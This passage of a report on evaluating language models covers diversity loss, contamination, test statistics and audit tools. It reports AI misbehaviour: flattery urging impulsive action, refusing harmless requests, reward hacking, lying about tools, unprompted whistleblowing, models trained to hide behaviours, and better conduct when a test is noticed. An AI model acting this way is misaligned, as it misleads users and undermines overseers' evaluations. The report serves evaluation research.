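Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by generating 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and comparing them. Summaries from RLHF were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from SFT. A stronger KL penalty, which in theory should preserve more of the original variety, reduced diversity further. They found no meaningful difference in diversity in initial tests of instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

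The 2026 domain-shift study found the same effect with DPO. It measured variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text. This was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and fell to 0.24 after adding DPO. Training with DPO, KTO or ORPO on the larger model's news summaries cut it to 0.07–0.08. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed one template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The judge's high scores did not reflect this loss of variety.

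However, preference tuning is not always the main cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage of post-training on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the model's outputs changed, as a share of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
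|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think's SFT answers came from only two models, which probably explains the large early loss of variety. DPO removed little more from Think because little was left. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and training on answers from more sources restored some variety. The same preference method can therefore look harmless or damaging depending on the training stage before it.

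Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, but 83% remained on IFEval, the test of following exact instructions. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues that found preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality answers. These results revise the simpler reading of Kirk and colleagues, in which every loss of diversity is harmful.

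Repeated sampling also becomes less useful for finding unreliable skills when a model's answers lose variety. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers were nearly identical. When such a model is wrong, more samples will often repeat the mistake.

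A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether they still can after tuning, by training models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the chosen side dominant and gradually weakened the models' ability to argue or choose the other side on request, even on topics left out of training. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Extra training on identifying it restored much of the ability and mostly left the default unchanged. Real tuning is rarely so one-sided, so the losses may be smaller in practice, but a developer can check for them by asking each checkpoint for both views.

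### Side effects in a Korean model

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, looked for unintended effects of the training. The first stage used SFT on 519 examples to make Qwen3.8-27B write short Korean answers without lists. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. A later stage used DPO on 2,757 pairs to make the model more careful with social stereotypes.

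Han tested each checkpoint on 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The text of these questions doesn't give enough information to answer them, so the right response is "unknown", but the base model gave a definite answer 18.6% of the time. Three training runs with the new style raised that rate by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. On its own, that would be weak evidence, because two of the three increases were within the margin of error.

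As a control, Han trained three more models on the same prompts with the original long answers. These models named an answer 1.4 to 1.6 points less often than the base model. The two groups differed by 2.3 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6), so the form of the training answers mattered, not just further training. Han could not establish which feature of the answers was responsible. Models trained on shortened originals fell between the two groups, and three runs with short answers that kept their expressions of doubt gave changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points.

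DPO reduced stereotyped answers from 17.2% to 6.7% of all questions. It changed 827 of 1,397 stereotyped answers to "unknown", and added only 11 on questions where the model had previously answered "unknown". A common measure, the share of stereotyped answers among questions the model did not answer with "unknown", rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. That rise could be mistaken for greater bias if readers didn't know that the model was answering far fewer questions. Developers should therefore report how often each checkpoint gives an answer other than "unknown", as well as what those answers are.

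DPO also had a side effect that a test of bias alone would not have found. On ordinary Korean prompts, the share of responses containing text in other scripts rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, and fragments of Chinese accounted for the increase. A different final stage, SFT on answers with financial warnings, brought the share back down to 6.3%.

Han also checked whether the model gave investors standard warnings without being asked, such as that they could lose money. The stricter of two automatic detectors found the required warnings 27.6% of the time before the style training and 6.1% afterwards. When Han asked both models for answers of the same length, the difference shrank to between three and five percentage points at 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Most of the drop could therefore come from shorter answers rather than lost knowledge. This result is less certain than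 the KoBBQ result because Han's records don't establish which checkpoint produced the investment answers.

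## Building tests from distributions the training did not cover

Comparing checkpoints reveals only the losses that existing tests cover, and many public tests resemble text the model saw in training. To find other blind spots, developers need questions that are rare or absent in the training distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets whose test data came from different hospitals, regions or users than the training data, or mixed them in different proportions. Models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar data. *Wild-Time* (2022) focused on changes over time, which some of the WILDS datasets had already included. Both benchmarks supply the training data, so researchers know exactly which test data are unfamiliar. Developers of language models rarely know this, so they have to choose questions that are probably unfamiliar and then check whether training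 included them.

### Choosing the questions

Developers can write new questions and keep them private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models on GSM8K, a public set of problems, and GSM1k, a set of 1,205 private problems written to match it. Some models did up to 8% worse on the private problems, while frontier models did about equally well on both sets. GSM1k could reveal memorised answers, but not a kind of mathematics that training had missed, because its problems deliberately resembled the old ones. To find a blind spot, the private questions must also cover material that the training data did not.

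Private questions can leak during testing, since an outsider who tests a proprietary model normally sends the questions to its developer. To guard against this, the GSM1k team kept a few extra problems that it never sent to developers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind is trying. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behind a cryptographic barrier meant to protect both the questions and the model's weights. However, keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

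Questions written after the training cutoff can be public and still be new to the model. The cutoff that matters is the last training stage's, since tuning data may be newer than pretraining data. These questions do not stay new for long. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that models may have seen part of a benchmark within months of its release. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. New questions can also test familiar skills, since this year's school exam probably resembles last year's.

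For languages and dialects, developers can translate an existing test or use questions written by native speakers. Translation keeps the questions the same, so differences in scores are easier to attribute to language. But a translated American exam still covers American law and history. Translation can also introduce awkward wording, as in the reward-model tests where rule-based translation into African American Language lowered every model's scores but texts written by people did not. Questions written by native speakers avoid both problems, but they cost more, and the exam in one language may be harder than the exam in another.

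Rewording a question or changing its numbers takes little effort, and developers can compare the model's scores on the variants with its score on the original. A much lower score on the variants suggests that the model relied on the familiar version, provided the changes did not make the question harder. If the score does not drop, developers still know little about how the model performs on other subjects, because the variants stay close to the original.

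Changing the task format can show whether a model has knowledge that it fails to use. A developer could ask for the same fact in a multiple-choice question, an open question and a task that requires an unfamiliar tool. If the model succeeds in one format and fails in another, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the cause. The developer has to allow for guessing, though, because a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% on open questions and 70% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

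### When a test is less new than it looks

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, enter the training data. It can hide a blind spot because the model recalls the test answers while remaining weak on the rest of the subject. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions about a regional legal system, and a developer tests it on 200 of them. If 80 of the 200 were in the training data and the model recalls every answer, it gets those 80 right plus half of the other 120, so it scores 70% instead of 50%.

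In 2024, the GSM1k results suggested that contamination was a minor problem for the best models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found severe contamination in some newer base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding test, 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

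When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of four models. Memorisation may have added less than those 16.6 points, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions that had not leaked (14.2 ÷ 14.6), close to its overall score of 98.6%. On GSM8K, it correctly answered about 86% of the questions that had not leaked and 92% of those that had. Either memorisation added little, or the model had also memorised questions that it did not recite. In both cases, these tests can no longer show how well the model would do on new questions.

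The evidence about finished agents is less direct. Qin and colleagues repeated the MaxxBench experiment, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of these drops could be because the changed tasks were harder. The GSM1k team had checked for a difference in difficulty by giving each set of problems to people for 15 minutes, who solved slightly more of the new ones.

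On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated grading rules that were not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A model could guess these ranges from general knowledge of choral music, so this example alone is weak evidence. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence, although an automatic judge counted the cases.

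Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes two searches. One looks for five-word sequences that test questions share with the pretraining corpus, giving more weight to rare ones. The other can find paraphrases by comparing the meaning of test questions with that of fine-tuning prompts. Word matching alone is not enough, because rewording a question often gets it past such filters. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes how translation can also hide a copy. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training on altered test questions still raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain.

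Outsiders can let a base model keep writing, as Qin and colleagues did, or compare models whose training ended before and after the test became public. They can also use detectors that check for signs of memorisation, such as unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of a question. These detectors are unreliable. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits were correct.

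A detector may also find nothing because the test has too few questions. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for estimating how many an audit needs. Let α be the share of questions that the model saw in training. Let *e* be the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the audit needs about

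(2.486 / (α*e*))²

questions. With *e* = 0.5, that is about 100 questions if half of them leaked, but nearly 2,500 if a tenth did. The auditor needs some questions that the model certainly saw and some that it certainly didn't to estimate *e*. The formula is only a rough guide. It failed in all nine of the cases in which Shihab and colleagues tested its recommended sample sizes directly, and they had more success by simulating the planned audit.

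### How many questions a slice needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model scores 70% on a slice of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%. With 50 questions, the margin is about 13 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, so a developer who wants a margin of 3 points needs about 800 questions in every slice.

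Comparing two slices is harder because both scores are uncertain. If each slice has 200 different questions and the model scores about 70% on both, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points. A 5-point gap between Hausa and Yoruba would then be weak evidence of a blind spot. If the questions are the same in both languages, the developer can measure the gap more precisely by counting the questions that the model answers correctly in only one language.

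Variants of a question are not fully independent either. Suppose the 200 questions form 50 families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then gives about as much information as 125 independent questions (200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2)), and the margin of error grows from 6 points to 8. Asking each question several times shows how consistent the model is, but it adds no new questions to the slice.

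### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released in November 2026, combines new questions, variants and repeated tries. The researchers collected social media examples of models failing at easy tasks and used them to define 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple, easy to relate to and surprising to get wrong, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four tries.

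The researchers wrote four variants of each question by changing details such as names, layout or the order of clauses, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left 315 families of five questions. Four people then tried each original question without a calculator, web search or AI. They answered 80.3% correctly, with a median time of 1.5 minutes. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other faults. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts in 20 categories, 316 of which include an image. Google published 112 prompts and keeps the other 432 private.

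People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that remained. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers had used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. It is still lower than the best models' scores on a single try, although people did not attempt the variants.

The researchers gave every prompt to each model six times. If *c* of the *n* = 6 answers are right, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the scores for a prompt are:

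- pass@1 = *c* / *n*, the chance that one try succeeds
- pass@4 = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4), the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds
- pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4), the chance that all four succeed

If five of six answers to a prompt are correct, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers. Every choice includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%, but only five choices leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 scores of a family's four prompts gives the family pass^4, the estimated chance that all 16 tries in the family succeed. A model that gets one of its 24 answers in a family wrong therefore has a family pass^4 of 33%.

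| Model | One try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. They also solved at least one prompt in every family, but this is a lenient standard, since it takes only one success in 16 tries. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from persistent failures, on prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from inconsistency, on prompts that it sometimes solved. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That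 variant had 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts had 11 failures combined.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these causes, and a second model attributed nearly the same share to visual errors. Most of the prompts had images, which partly explains the high share, but the nine best models also had lower family scores on prompts with images (64% to 89%) than on text alone (83% to 97%).

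More reasoning improved results on the visual tasks only slightly. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 on vision. People did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst, so developers can't rely on human intuition to predict which tasks a model will do well on.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so they did not influence the selection, but they may share weaknesses with the older models that did. WILDS has a similar limitation, since Koh and colleagues chose only datasets in which the change of distribution lowered accuracy. To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, a developer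 needs a random sample of real requests. Selected failures are better suited to finding weaknesses and checking whether a new model still has them.

### Separating language from local knowledge

If a model answers a Hausa question about Nigerian law incorrectly, the cause may be poor Hausa or a gap in its legal knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that helps distinguish these causes. The test has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams, each with an English translation. GPT-5.5 translated the questions and sorted them by how much their answers depended on place.

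The table compares two of the four question categories, general and local. General questions, such as those about mathematics or physics, have the same answers everywhere. Local questions cover topics, such as folk practices or traditional instruments, that people write about mostly in the region's own language. The scores are averages across languages, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | General, original language | General, English | Local, original language | Local, English |
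|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Qwen 3 scored 7.3 points lower on general questions in the original languages than on the same questions in English. The subject matter was the same, so the difference suggests weaker language skills. In English, it scored 26.5 points lower on local questions than on general ones. This suggests that it lacks local knowledge, though the local questions may be harder. A developer would need different data to fix each weakness.

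The first three models in the table, which newer releases have since replaced, did better in the original languages even on general questions. Mathematics should not be harder in English, so the translations may contain errors, since people did not check all of them. Contamination may also explain the gap, because a model could have seen the original exam question but not its new translation. Both problems make it hard to tell how much of the advantage on local questions comes from remembering local facts better in the local language.

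*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and separated general language ability from access to local knowledge. The models were generally more proficient in English, but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. A raw score combines the two effects, so weaker proficiency in the local language can hide this advantage. This may be why 18 of the 20 open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested did better in English on questions about a particular region.

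On some questions, almost every model was wrong in both languages. The 23 models as a group did no better than chance on 13.6% of the region-specific questions. The share exceeded 30% for a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Missing knowledge is the most likely cause, but a wrong answer key would produce the same result, so native speakers should check a sample before a developer collects new training data.

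*MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions written in each language rather than translated, offers some evidence that training data can explain such gaps. A French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 13.1% correctly, while a general multilingual model of the same size answered 3.6%. The two models probably differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between matched training runs.

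Overall rankings can also mislead a developer who is choosing a model for one language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score on INCLUDE-2.0 in the original languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those. Scores for single countries are even less certain. Romanou and colleagues compared countries that share a language only if they had at least 30 questions about the region, but a score of 70% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

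## Finding failures nobody thought to test for

Developers have to decide what to test, so a failure nobody imagined can get past even a large set of evaluations. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days, even though the update had passed its checks.

### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

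The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

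Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in its release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update.

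The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in the A/B test. An independent check has to measure something that training did not reward.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

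OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. The new evaluations can catch sycophancy if it returns, but hands-on testing and early trials are more likely to catch a different kind of problem. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with this use, where sycophancy can be especially harmful.

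### Sorting results into slices

Developers can start by searching existing test results for slices of the data with unusually many errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) cites methods from before ChatGPT for finding systematic errors in deep learning models, such as Spotlight (2021) and Domino (2022).

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree of capabilities. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and a second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups questions that require similar skills and keeps dividing each group until every branch ends in a single question. A language model then names each group by summarising the groups inside it.

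EvalTree starts its search for weaknesses at the top of the tree. At each group, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the developer chose. It reports the group only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all its sufficiently large subgroups. Without this rule, it could report "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

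*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by cause instead of by subject. A language model reads each wrong answer, compares it with correct answers from other models where these exist, and labels the first major mistake. It then sorts the labels into categories. About 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required, which the researchers consider a neglected problem.

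Knowing the cause helps a developer choose a repair, but these categories include only failures. A category can be large just because many questions give the model a chance to make that mistake. To find a blind spot, the developer also has to know how many such questions the model got right. EvalTree avoids this problem by grouping all the questions, including those the model answered correctly.

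A model can also do poorly on a group of questions because the test is faulty. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a group of prompts on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the prompts asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that provided it over those that refused. Developers therefore have to read the questions and answers before calling a weakness a blind spot. No method of sorting a benchmark's questions can reveal a weakness in a language or subject that the benchmark leaves out.

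### Why each find needs fresh questions

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires repeated failures on similar items to establish a weakness, because one wrong answer is not enough. But a developer who searches enough slices of the data will find repeated failures by chance.

If a model has a true error rate of 10% on each of 100 slices of 50 questions, it should make about five errors per slice, and the chance of ten or more in any one slice is about 2.5%. So two or three slices will show an error rate of 20% or higher even though the model has no blind spot. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree's statistical tests do not correct for the number of groups it examines. But they checked its results on separate questions, and accuracy in the weak groups generally stayed below the threshold.

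One remedy is to require stronger evidence in the first test. To keep the chance of any false finds below 5%, the developer would have to ignore every slice with fewer than 14 errors (28%). But a slice with a true error rate of 20% would reach 14 errors only 11% of the time, so this rule would miss most blind spots with that error rate.

It is usually better to use the first test to choose candidates, then retest those on new questions. With 200 new questions per candidate and a cut-off of 30 errors (15%), a slice with a true error rate of 10% would fail less than 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would fail about 97% of the time. Retesting three candidates takes 600 questions, compared with 20,000 to write 200 for every slice. The first test can still miss a real blind spot, since a slice with a true error rate of 20% has only a 56% chance of showing ten or more errors in 50 questions.

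The new questions also give a fairer estimate of how bad the problem is, because the developer picked the candidates for their poor first scores, and bad luck probably contributed to some of those scores. The new questions should cover the whole slice, because rewording the questions that the model failed shows only whether it keeps failing those.

### Searching for prompts that cause failures

Other methods generate new prompts and learn from the target model's answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called SURF, which looks for ordinary requests that trigger the wrong kind of response. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

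The developer first describes a fault in words, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "uses formal language", which the researchers extracted from a public set of fine-tuning prompts. The search then repeats four steps:

1. SURF picks up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It usually does this 360 times per round.
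2. The target model answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. The next round picks attributes in proportion to their weights.

If "uses formal language" appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170. An attribute that appears in only one kept prompt, with a score of 75, has a weight of 75, so SURF picks formal language more than twice as often. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each one tended to settle on a different kind of prompt.

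The table shows what percentage of 75 prompts from the end of each search produced a clear fault. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

| Model | Refuses harmless request | Wrongly contradicts user | Ignores user's needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
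| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

Because the search tried thousands of prompts and kept the worst, a model can score 100% without refusing every harmless request. A model that scores 0% may still fail on prompts the search missed. Murray and colleagues consider such misses a possible reason for the low scores on needless mathematics.

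To check that the failures weren't flukes, the researchers took the 45 top prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the mathematics search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable, but the test doesn't measure how often real users write such prompts.

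Tülu 3's training data are public, so Murray and colleagues could search them for causes of the model's failures. The model sometimes wrote code when a request merely used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, which has different training data, changed little. A logic test in the usual layout would have missed this blind spot.

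SURF finds unexpected prompts, but someone still has to specify which fault to look for. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, allows a broader search. A person writes a short instruction about a situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model then plans a scenario, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and talks with the target model over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each finished conversation on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying conversations.

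In its pilot of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. In some scenarios, models working for fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. When the researchers varied the scenario, some models did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

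### How much automated auditors miss

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if the auditor would probably have found a fault that was there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an auditor finds a planted fault, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

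The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best added tool. In that tool, another model wrote many varied passages, the target continued them as plain text, and the investigator saw the results. Summaries of Petri conversations lowered the success rate to 30.9%. Investigators that read them asked the target about a third as many questions, and half of these investigators asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were often irrelevant. Petri's standard instructions focused on a fairly narrow set of high-stakes situations.

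Repeating the same audit doesn't necessarily help. With chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The investigator rarely found by chatting that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the target write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic.

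These success rates do not carry over directly to blind spots. Accidental gaps should be easier to find because the model has not learned to hide them, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than those that arise more diffusely. A report of no faults still gives little assurance when the auditor misses nearly two thirds of known ones.

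Audit scores for the same target also depend on what the auditor can read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on a scale from 1 to 10 rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract, so it probably came more from a better explanation of the fault than from the records. For another pairing, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on.

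Each average came from about 20 conversations, and the codebase and records had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. But the differences for reward hacking are large enough to make a single Petri score hard to interpret. A developer comparing two models has to give the auditor the same instructions and materials for both.

A target may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, but the problem remains. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about being under evaluation. Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

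### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids invented scenarios by replaying earlier user conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI described its version in June 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
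2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A grader model checks the replies for each kind on the list, including any that the audit added. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

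The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release. The tests on earlier releases were retrospective.

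These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
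| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
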